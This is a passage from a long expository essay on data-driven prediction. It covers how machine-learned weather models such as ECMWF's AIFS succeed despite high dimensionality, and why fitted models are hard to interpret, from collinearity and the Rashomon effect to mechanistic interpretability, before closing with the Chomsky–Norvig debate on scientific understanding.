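The last figure is more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. In *Prediction and Inference*, Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024) think the atmosphere most likely has between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions. In a more generous estimate, the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two atmospheric flow patterns that match to within observational error. The US climate agency quotes his estimate in *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*.

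The difficulty of finding close matches in past data does not depend on chaos. Twenty clock hands that turn steadily at unrelated speeds are perfectly predictable, but it takes about 10²⁰ observations to see all of them return to within a twentieth of a turn, on either side, of where they started.

The number of variables can be misleading too, because friction often confines a system to a small part of its possible states. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a toy atmosphere that Lorenz had devised, with the variables arranged in a ring. With 21 variables its motion had about 3.1 effective dimensions, and with 20 variables, oddly, it had 6.6. A hundred past states were enough to find a match within 1 percent in the 21-variable version, while ten million were too few in the other. (The formula (L/ε)^D would have asked for over a million states in the easier case, so it is a better guide to how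 fast the requirement grows than to its exact size.)

Tides are the best-known success of forecasting from past records. Physicists have had the equations since Laplace, but applying them to real coastlines is very difficult. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead described the water level at a port as a sum of 10 or 20 regular waves and set the size of each wave from the port's records. Kelvin's machine of gears and pulleys then added the waves up. Cecconi and colleagues attribute the success to the low number of effective dimensions, between three and four. But Kelvin and Darwin also knew the frequencies of the waves from astronomy, and they fitted a formula to the records, which did not require the sea to return to an earlier state.

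### The art of modelling

Hosni and Vulpiani conclude that data science works best together with what they call the art of modelling, a large part of which is choosing the variables. They were replying to the ecologist George Sugihara, whose group had announced "equation-free" forecasting of ecosystems in 2015. Such methods can use a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which says that enough successive readings of a single quantity can substitute for the full state of a deterministic system. The theorem is correct, but the method still needs analogues, which are past states close to the present one, so in practice it fails above five or six dimensions.

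Their example of good modelling also comes from ecology. Umberto D'Ancona had noticed that sharks and rays made up a growing share of the catch in three Adriatic ports during the First World War, when there was very little fishing. His future father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, looked for an explanation. He wrote x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, and assumed that the two meet at random, like molecules in a gas:

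dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

Suppose prey multiply at a rate a and predators starve at a rate c, while meetings between them reduce the prey at a rate b and add predators at a rate d. The populations balance when the number of prey is x = c/d and the number of predators is y = a/b. If fishing removes a fraction e of both each year, a falls by e and c rises by e, so the balance moves to x = (c + e)/d and y = (a − e)/b. Fishing therefore increases the prey and reduces the predators, and a war that stops the fishing does the reverse. A record of catches from years of steady fishing, however long, would not have shown how the populations respond when fishing changes.

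Hosni and Vulpiani's other main example, the history of weather forecasting, is weaker. Lewis Fry Richardson realised that one could forecast weather by solving the equations of fluid motion and heat. He tried it by hand with observations from 20 May 1910 and got a disappointing six-hour forecast. In the 1950s Jule Charney and John von Neumann found that his equations had been too accurate, because they also described fast waves that don't matter for the weather but spoiled the calculation. Simpler equations without the fast waves worked. Hosni and Vulpiani infer that more data can lead to worse predictions, but Richardson's problem was too much detail in his equations, not too many observations. The story does support their point about variables, since Charney and von Neumann had to work out which motions to ignore.

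### Three barriers

Succi and Coveney add objections from the study of complex systems. They name three barriers for science, which they think machine learning will have trouble overcoming:

- **Nonlinearity:** effects are out of proportion to their causes, as in chaos.
- **Non-locality:** distant parts of a system affect one another. Among stars, for example, each one pulls on all the others, so doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of interactions.
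- **High dimension:** a few grams of matter have more than 10²³ variables.

They also warn that extreme events are more common in complex systems than the bell curve implies. If human heights followed one of the alternatives, the Lorentz distribution, with a centre of 1.75 metres and a width of 10 centimetres, about 3 percent of people would be taller than 2.75 metres. Averages settle slowly when extremes are common. Halving the error of an estimate normally takes four times as much data, but it may take 256 times as much for a statistic that gives great weight to extremes.

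Succi and Coveney overstate the obstacle that nonlinearity poses to machine learning. They say that machine learning assumes smooth relationships and is therefore useless for many chaotic systems, whose structure is fractal (jagged at every scale). But the fractal is usually the set of states that the system visits over a long time. The rule that leads from one state to the next can be smooth, as it is in Lorenz's equations, and a network only has to learn the rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) describes a network that did this for a standard model of turbulence. Without the equation, it predicted the system's motion for eight Lyapunov times. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time, and so about 3,000-fold in eight. When the researchers combined the network with a physical model, the forecast lasted for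 twelve Lyapunov times. This supports Hosni and Vulpiani's advice to use both, though the network had already done well on its own.

The various obstacles therefore limit different methods:

| Obstacle | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Small errors grow | Every forecast, even one from exact equations |
| Nobody knows which variables matter | Every method |
| Distant parts strongly affect each other | Every method, by raising its cost, and above all methods that learn local rules |
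| Extreme events are rare in the record | Methods that learn only from that record |
| Whole states almost never recur | Only methods that wait for a match |

Succi and Coveney named weather forecasting and protein folding as two problems that remained very hard to model. AlphaFold 2 soon made great progress in predicting protein structures, and weather forecasting changed just as quickly.

### Weather models trained on past weather

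The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists regard as the best physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Like other such models, it divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion step by step. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the centre has also run a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), since 25 February 2025. The network learned from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that ECMWF added an ensemble version in July 2025, which produces a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes.

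ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the IFS for most variables, at ranges of up to 15 days. AIFS can forecast rain up to a day further ahead than the IFS with the same accuracy. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better, though it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid points are 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the IFS, and ECMWF still considers the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for the interaction of the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system.

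The US weather agency followed in December 2025. Its network forecasts 16 days ahead in about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 percent of the computing power of the agency's physics-based model, according to *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of the evidence.

### Why the dimension argument did not stop them

As in Lorenz's day, the atmosphere has so many dimensions that its whole state is unlikely to come close to repeating within a record only decades long. Neural networks succeed because their forecasts don't depend on such a repeat.

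Suppose 20 weather stations form a ring and each reports one of ten levels. The ring has 10²⁰ possible states, so the wait for a complete match would be about as long as the one in the last row of the table of waiting times. If each station's next reading depends only on its own present reading and those of its two neighbours, by the same rule everywhere, there are only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations to learn, and every map of the ring supplies 20 examples. If all combinations are equally common, it takes about 7,500 examples on average to see each at least once. That is 375 maps, or a little over six hours at one map a minute. If the rule is also smooth, fewer maps are enough, because a model can estimate the results of combinations it hasn't seen from similar ones.

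The real atmosphere is close enough to this. Most of these networks forecast about six hours at a time and use each forecast as the starting point for the next. Even air moving at 180 kilometres an hour travels only about 1,000 kilometres in that time, so the weather at the end of a step depends mainly on conditions in the surrounding region. Regional patterns recur often, and a cold front over Canada follows the same physics as one over Russia.

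Platzer and colleagues describe how analogue forecasters now reduce the number of dimensions, which together with larger records often lets them find good analogues. The forecasters then collect a few dozen analogues and fit a straight-line rule to how those states changed. Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, compares waiting for a closer match with fitting a rule, using Lorenz's three-variable model of convection. He calculates that a match ten times closer takes about 112 times as long to appear, while a fitted estimator becomes ten times more precise after only about 18 more steps. He acknowledges that the two kinds of precision aren't the same, so the comparison is only rough.

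Cecconi and colleagues extended the dimension limit to every method that has to collect enough recurrences. The limit still holds, but a method that learns local rules only has to collect local recurrences. Hosni and Vulpiani went further in 2017, writing that without a theory one can only rely on analogues. AIFS shows that they were mistaken. A network that learns local rules has an inductive bias, but this assumes far less about the atmosphere than the equations of fluid motion do. The same bias would suit a system of stars badly, because gravity acts over long distances.

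### Records and very strong storms

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that models trained on past weather fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. According to Lee, they found that ECMWF's physics-based model consistently forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The result seemed to confirm that fitted models extrapolate poorly while equations hold everywhere.

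Later work found another explanation. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that these networks in effect learn to forecast the mean or median of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be 45°C with a probability of 10 percent, which would be a record, and 35°C otherwise. A network that aims at the mean forecasts 36°C. A physics-based model calculates one possible outcome, so on such days it might say 45°C one time in ten. Neither knows more than the other, but they get very different scores:

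| | Always forecasts 36°C | Forecasts 45°C one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 9 | 18 |
| Records it forecasts | None | 1 in 10 |
| False alarms for each correct one | None | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues looked at days when a record had occurred, which favours the second forecaster, whereas a measure that heavily penalises false alarms favours the first. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* separated the information in the real models' forecasts from the way it was expressed, and found that all the models provided similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also corrected for differences in expression, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking levels.

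A better remedy is to compare ensembles, which can express a 10 percent chance directly. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared networks with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land. The networks did better in every region and at every forecast range considered, and missed fewer heat records. Measurements from weather stations gave the same result. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that such networks also did better for most of the other variables examined, even when values went beyond local historical records.

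So the networks can forecast events that are unprecedented where they occur. This takes less extrapolation than it seems to, because a temperature that breaks the record in Paris may be ordinary in Madrid, and the network has learned from both. A storm stronger than any in the training data, anywhere on Earth, is a harder test. AIFS tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, which is a reason for caution, although its coarse grid may be partly responsible, since a storm's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre.

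Averaging also explains why a network's forecasts can be physically odd. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the mean of the two outcomes is two weak storms, which the atmosphere would never produce together. ECMWF uses ensembles to reduce this problem, because each member can show one definite outcome. The 2025 version of its AIFS model also included physical constraints on its output, which substantially improved its rain forecasts. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) reports that an experimental version has learned physically consistent relationships between the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and the surface of the ocean. The paper's two hurricane examples are encouraging but not a systematic test.

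### Physics in the training data

AIFS contains no equations of motion, but physical equations helped produce nearly all its training data. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave large gaps in their coverage of the atmosphere, and ECMWF fills them by combining the observations with a short forecast from the IFS. The result, called an "analysis", is a complete and physically plausible estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. ECMWF applied the same procedure to old observations to create ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

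ECMWF trained the current AIFS ensemble on ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2022, and then on its operational analyses for 2018 to 2024. The network learned how the atmosphere changes by training on states that already obeyed the equations fairly closely, with winds, pressures and temperatures that were consistent with one another. AIFS also starts each forecast from an analysis that the IFS helped to make.

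In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which changed the analyses that AIFS receives. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new ensemble's Arctic forecasts are worse than those its predecessor made from the old analyses. The Arctic itself had not changed, so this was a distribution shift caused by revising the physical model. Training on some data from the revised model reduced the problem, and ECMWF expects more such data to reduce it further.

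AIFS is more accurate than the physical model that supplied its data, so it must be more than a fast summary of what physicists already knew. The analyses it was trained on contain real observations as well as equations, so a network can learn from them where the physical model's forecasts go wrong. But AIFS can't show whether a network could have learned to forecast without the equations.

ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a version of AIFS trained only on observations, without ERA5 or an analysis to start from. It reads the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour blocks, forms an internal estimate of the state of the atmosphere and predicts what the instruments will record next. Experiments on past cases produced skilful forecasts several days ahead, and a prototype has been running in real time on a limited selection of instruments since autumn 2026.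 If AI-DOP comes to match AIFS, meteorologists will be able to forecast from measurements without solving the equations of the atmosphere at any stage. They will still need physics to build the satellites and interpret some of the signals, and someone will still have to decide what to measure.

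## Why fitted models are hard to interpret

AIFS forecasts the weather well, but nobody can learn how the atmosphere works by reading the model's parameters. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can say what a fitted model has learned and why it gives a particular output. The lack of interpretability is called opacity. Even a regression with two parameters can be hard to interpret, although people usually blame opacity on the size of neural networks, which does make it worse.

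### Two fertilisers

Suppose an agronomist wants to predict the wheat yield of 100 fields from the nitrogen and phosphorus that farmers put on them. Let y be the yield in tonnes per hectare and n and p the amounts of fertiliser, all counted from their averages. One unit of n or p is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. In truth, both fertilisers help equally:

y = n + p + noise

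The noise covers everything else that affects the yield and has a standard deviation of 1. Most farmers buy the two fertilisers ready-mixed, so n and p have a correlation of 0.99. Here are three models she might end up with:

| Model | What it suggests | Average squared error | Predicted gain from one more unit of nitrogen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = n + p | Both help equally | 1.00 | 1 tonne |
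| y = 2n | Only nitrogen helps | 1.02 | 2 tonnes |
| y = 2p | Only phosphorus helps | 1.02 | None |

The predictions of the first two models differ by n − p, which is close to zero in nearly every field. Any of the three models is good enough for forecasting the harvest, but each implies a different answer about whether phosphorus is worth buying.

Least squares still picks one pair of weights, though largely by luck. A weight's standard error is the typical size of its error from one sample to the next, and a correlation of r between two predictors multiplies it by

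1 / √(1 − r²) = 1 / √0.0199 ≈ 7.1

With 100 fields, the standard error of each weight rises from 0.1 to 0.7. In about 8 percent of such samples, nitrogen would get a negative weight, as if it harmed the wheat. The agronomist would need 5,000 fields to bring the standard error back to 0.1. Even with 100 fields, though, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of only 0.1, so the agronomist can estimate the effect of the mixture well but not the contribution of each ingredient.

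Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It seems to go away if nobody recorded the phosphorus. A regression on nitrogen alone gives a weight of about 1.99 with a standard error of 0.1, which is precise but twice nitrogen's real effect. The general rule is that the weight on n becomes

(effect of n) + (effect of the omitted variable) × (its slope on n)

or 1 + 1 × 0.99 in this case. An omitted variable can even reverse the sign. Suppose that good soil adds 2 tonnes per unit, and that farmers put more nitrogen on poor soil, so that the slope is −0.8. Soil is then a confounder, and without it nitrogen gets a weight of 1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6.

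Breiman describes a real case in which a well-known statistician regressed the salaries of a university's faculty on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, such as papers published and teaching record. The weight on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of sex discrimination. Breiman asks whether the data could be used to answer the question at all. The weight measures the pay gap that remains after the regression has allowed for the other 25 variables, so it depends on what they are. If women did worse on some unrecorded measure, the weight would exaggerate discrimination. If the teaching evaluations were themselves biased against women, the weight would understate it.

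### The Rashomon effect

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories. If an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation with five of them, there are about 140,000 possible combinations, and many will usually come within 1 percent of the lowest error. Breiman gives three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

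Flexible models can also differ from each other yet predict about equally well. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. He got 32 distinct solutions that had about equal test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

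A good fit is evidence for an equation, but when rival equations fit almost as well, the evidence for them is almost as strong. This makes it risky to read any one model as a description of nature. An analyst who publishes the equation with the lowest error, and concludes that its five variables are the important ones, might have named five others if a few cases had been missing from the data.

Researchers now call a collection of nearly equally good models the Rashomon set, which *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* defines as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. For the wheat fields and a tolerance of 2 percent, the set includes models that give nitrogen any weight from 0 to 2, but the sum of the two weights always lies between 1.86 and 2.14. A property shared by all the good models is therefore much safer to report than one found in a single model. The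 computer scientist Cynthia Rudin builds on this idea in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), which describes a method from her laboratory that finds many good models on many resamples of the data and reports how each variable's importance varies among them.

Rudin thinks such methods can reveal fairly reliably which variables matter to the process that generated the data. But if nobody recorded phosphorus, every model in the set will lack it, and they will all give nitrogen the same wrong weight.

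### Three kinds of opacity

A person who uses a neural network may not know how training arrived at its parameters. When someone fits a straight line, a formula gives the best slope directly from the measurements. A network's parameters depend on the data, but also on their random starting values and the order of the training examples, so nobody can explain why a particular parameter ended up at, say, 0.37.

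The user may also not understand what the trained network computes, even though anyone with the file can list every multiplication. Size alone is enough to cause this problem. Each step in a decision tree with a million yes-no questions is simple, but no one could keep the whole tree in mind.

Finally, the user may not know how the computation relates to the world. Google Flu Trends was opaque only in this way. Its engineers understood the fitting procedure and the formula, but not why people typed the queries, so they could not foresee the change in 2009. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject.

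Most interpretability research studies what a trained model computes. The three main approaches are explaining a finished model's outputs, building a readable model from the start, and examining a network's internal parts.

### Sharing out a prediction

Feature attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the model's inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, and works like this:

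1. Start from the average prediction over all cases.
2. Reveal the inputs one at a time, and note how much the prediction changes with each. For inputs still hidden, average the predictions over their possible values.
3. Repeat this for every order in which the inputs could appear, and average each input's changes.

Shapley values measure each input's average effect on a prediction over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. They always add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. Thirty inputs can be added in about 3 × 10³² orders, so programs such as SHAP use approximations.

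Consider a field with one unit more than average of each fertiliser. All three wheat models predict 2 extra tonnes. How they share out the credit depends on what counts as a "possible value" in step 2. The program can draw the hidden amount from all the fields, or only from fields that match the amount already revealed:

| Model | Credit to n and p, drawing from all fields | Credit to n and p, drawing from matching fields |
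|---|---|---|
| y = n + p | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| y = 2n | 2 and 0 | 1.01 and 0.99 |
| y = 2p | 0 and 2 | 0.99 and 1.01 |

Drawing from all fields describes each model correctly, so the answer changes with the model. Drawing from matching fields attributes 0.99 tonnes to phosphorus in a model that doesn't use phosphorus. This is misleading about the model, but it reflects the fact that the two fertilisers almost always appear together in the fields. It doesn't show that both fertilisers work, since the shares would be nearly the same if only nitrogen did.

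People also draw conclusions from attributions that the attributions don't support. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends such methods but cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that some of them, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. For example, in a model with a single input, the attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the model predicts wheat yield from nitrogen, and yield is highest at a moderate dose. A field slightly past that dose still has an above-average predicted yield, so nitrogen gets a positive attribution, even though adding more would lower the prediction. Changing the input slightly and recomputing the prediction would show this effect directly.

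### Models small enough to read

Rudin thinks that for many purposes nobody should need to explain an opaque model, because a readable one would predict just as well. Her approach is to choose a form small enough to fit on an index card, have a computer search for the most accurate model of that form, and compare it with more complicated models on held-out data. One such form is the generalised additive model:

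prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve that a person can plot. In a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, for example, the curve for age can fall steeply and then level off, while a linear regression would have to use a straight line.

Breiman thought that accuracy generally requires complexity, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin responds using Breiman's own Rashomon effect. If very many complicated models predict about equally well, and simple formulas can closely imitate complicated ones, then some simple formula is probably among the good models. Noise in the outcomes makes this more likely, because it makes the differences between models harder to detect.

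She also points out that Breiman judged decision trees by his own 1984 program, CART, which chooses a tree's questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best overall tree. Current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

Rudin's evidence includes her own work on New York City's power grid, which began in 2007. Her team had to predict fires and explosions in manholes from repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. With the readable model, the team could discuss the results with the power company's engineers, whose comments helped them find faults in the data and improve the accuracy. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, one of the commentators on Breiman's paper, had similarly reported in 2001 that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection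 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

Her claim covers noisy outcomes recorded in tables, such as those in medicine, credit and criminal justice. She accepts that neural networks dominate in images and language, where the input almost determines the answer. Her argument doesn't imply that a model small enough to fit on an index card could do what AlphaFold 2 does. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries a compromise by fixing the set of concepts and the way to calculate their contributions before training. Different training runs still produce different parameters, but people can interpret them all using the same concepts.

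A model can be easy to read without describing the world, though. The formula y = 2n is very easy to read, but it is wrong about phosphorus. Rudin herself says that a model can be interpretable without being causal. For example, past crimes help predict future ones but don't cause them.

### How a small network adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its parameters and internal activity. Its classic success came in 2023, with a network that did modular addition. In modular addition, the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, here with 113 hours instead of 12, so 100 + 20 = 7.

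Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

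Nanda found that the network had learned to add by rotating. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It turns the numbers a and b into the angles wa and wb, storing the sine and cosine of each.
2. It combines them by a formula from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.
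4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and picks the c with the highest total.

Several values of k are necessary because with only one, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The team tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others improved them. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with short formulas in sines and cosines, and the accuracy didn't change. Their account also explained the sudden jump in accuracy. The rotation method had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass, but accuracy rose only when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

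Few explanations of a neural network are as complete, but this one took a lot of manual work and applies only to this kind of network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reports that networks without a transformer's attention mechanism can learn to add by methods that don't use these identities. Knowing how one network adds therefore doesn't show how another does the same arithmetic.

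Whether a network looks opaque also depends on the mathematics used to analyse it. When researchers analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found all frequencies mixed together and suspected that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had chosen the wrong analysis. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. An analysis based on these exponents shows that the networks multiply using the rotation method for addition.

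### Tracing language models

Large language models have far more parts, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an image network, in which one unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the neurons' activity as a combination of "features" from a very large dictionary, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they estimate how strongly each active feature influences later ones and the final answer. They then remove weak connections and label the features by the texts that activate them. The result is an attribution graph, a map of how the model got from the prompt to its answer.

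In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. But the researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

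Research in 2026 has made the method less laborious, but its results are still incomplete. Labelling features used to take people a lot of time, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do it instead. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the dictionaries contain so many features that testing each by direct intervention is impractical, so researchers rely on approximations and get partial maps. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for one circuit for a whole task, which may miss what is specific to a single case.

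The dictionaries may not be necessary. Researchers adopted them because they believed individual neurons were uninterpretable, but *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as those made of learned features. If several descriptions of the same network work about equally well, the Rashomon effect applies to explanations of models as well as to the models themselves.

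### From the model to the phenomenon

Explaining a model does not by itself explain the phenomenon the model predicts. The Dallas graph shows how Claude found its answer but adds nothing to our knowledge of Texas. Oh describes the problem with three functions: the one nature follows, the model that approximates it, and the explanation that approximates the model. Errors can enter at both approximations, and most tests of explanations check only the second.

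Freiesleben and colleagues ask when interpreting a model supports conclusions about the world. In a traditional scientific model, they say, every element stands for something. Their example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematical skills. On a scale from 0 to 20, a simple regression gives

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

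Each of the two fitted numbers in the regression can be interpreted on its own. The model predicts a maths grade of about 10.46 for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and another 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese. Laura then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes, which reduces the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. The regression used only one attribute, so this isn't a fair comparison of simple and complex models. A single weight in the network can't be interpreted by itself, because it may raise or lower the predicted grade depending on all the other weights.

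Freiesleben and colleagues call it "hopeless" to analyse such elements one by one. The modular addition study shows that this was too pessimistic about understanding networks. For learning about pupils, however, their alternative is more useful. They treat the network as a whole as an estimate of something in the world, and question it in five steps:

1. Put the scientific question in mathematical form. Laura asks for the average maths grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
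2. Check that a perfect predictor could answer it. For squared error, a perfect predictor gives the average maths grade of pupils with a given set of attributes. Averaging its predictions over all pupils with the same Portuguese grade therefore answers Laura's question.
3. Define that calculation so that it works for any model, and so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
4. Carry it out with the trained network and the available data.
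5. Estimate the uncertainty, from both the limited data and the differences between equally good networks.

Laura finds that maths grades rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Outside that range, few pupils provide data, and the uncertainty is too large to draw a conclusion. Her estimate of the uncertainty assumes that training finds the correct relation on average, an assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

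The third step partly avoids the Rashomon effect. For fields with one extra unit of nitrogen, whatever their phosphorus level, the three wheat models predict average gains of 1.99, 2 and 1.98 tonnes. They agree because the question is about fields like those in the data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore warn against methods that feed a model unrealistic combinations of inputs. Such methods may be useful for checking the model but not for learning about the world.

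Laura could have answered her question without the network, by averaging the pupils' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model when the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future.

The answers also describe only associations, so they don't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Similarly, all three of the agronomist's models correctly predict a better harvest on fields with more nitrogen, but to find out what nitrogen does by itself, she has to persuade some farmers to stop buying the mixture.

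## Whether an opaque model can give scientific understanding

Some scientists call a model a success if it predicts well, even when nobody can say why it does. Others say such a model does not achieve the aim of science. The best-known argument over this was about models of language.

### What counts as success

In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models trained on text. Chomsky answered that the work had some successes and a lot of failures, and that it used a notion of success that was new in the history of science. "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data," he said. Norvig responded with *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

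Chomsky had given his reasons in a lecture the year before, which Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* quotes. Physicists found the laws of motion through experiments far removed from natural conditions, he said, not by filming falling leaves and analysing the videos. A model fitted to enough videos might well predict where a leaf will land without having to separate the effects of gravity, drag and gusts of wind, which all act on the leaf at once. A physicist who drops the leaf in a vacuum sees the effect of gravity alone.

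Norvig replied that accurate description has always been part of science. He looked through the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in the sciences, and judged that every item was more about accurate modelling than insight, though all offered some insight. He admits he may be biased. Even if he is right about every item, this shows only how scientists spend most of their time, and they may be collecting descriptions in the hope of explaining them later. His other replies are stronger. Engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Although nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them, people can study where a model succeeds, where it fails and how its performance changes with the amount of data.

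In the Language Log post, Mark Liberman, a linguist who had taken Chomsky's courses, accepts Chomsky's claim that the main goal of science is explanation but disputes his claim about its methods, using Chomsky's own example of research on bees. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for that research, took it up because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch didn't believe this because he had learned from fieldwork how bees react to bright flowers. He and his student Martin Lindauer then collected very detailed records of what bees do in natural conditions. Liberman thinks the field's main problem was that it had too few such records. The example shows that observation can correct a misleading experiment, although von Frisch was also looking for an explanation.

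Chomsky also had older, more technical objections. However many times a speaker repeats "ever" in "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb still has to agree with "she". A model that predicts each word from the previous n words can't get this right once there are more than n repetitions. Norvig agrees, but says the objection applies only to models of that type. Chomsky also observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered either. He thought this counted against statistical models. In a statistical model that Pereira later trained on newspaper text, the first sentence was 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published before 1955, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

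Large language models have since shown that statistical models can write fluent, grammatical text. A transformer can use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one, so it can handle a few dozen repetitions of "ever". It is still unsettled whether such a model explains anything about human language. One of Chomsky's objections is that a system that could learn any language equally well, including ones no child could learn, would not explain why human languages are as they are. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested whether a small version of GPT-2 learns this way by training it on twelve languages and on altered versions designed to be impossible for people to learn. The model mostly learned the real languages more easily, but not always, and its learning biases were weaker than those of humans.

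This is the kind of study Norvig had recommended. It gives linguists evidence about how much of a human preference can arise without a built-in grammar, and they didn't need to examine the model's parameters to get it. But the model and a child could share a preference for different reasons, so the result doesn't explain why the child has it.

### Knowing that, knowing why and understanding

Chomsky and Norvig were partly arguing about different achievements. In one form of malaria, the fever returns every other day. A doctor who has seen enough cases knows that a patient who was feverish on Monday will be feverish on Wednesday. Knowing that something will happen requires only a true belief with good enough support.

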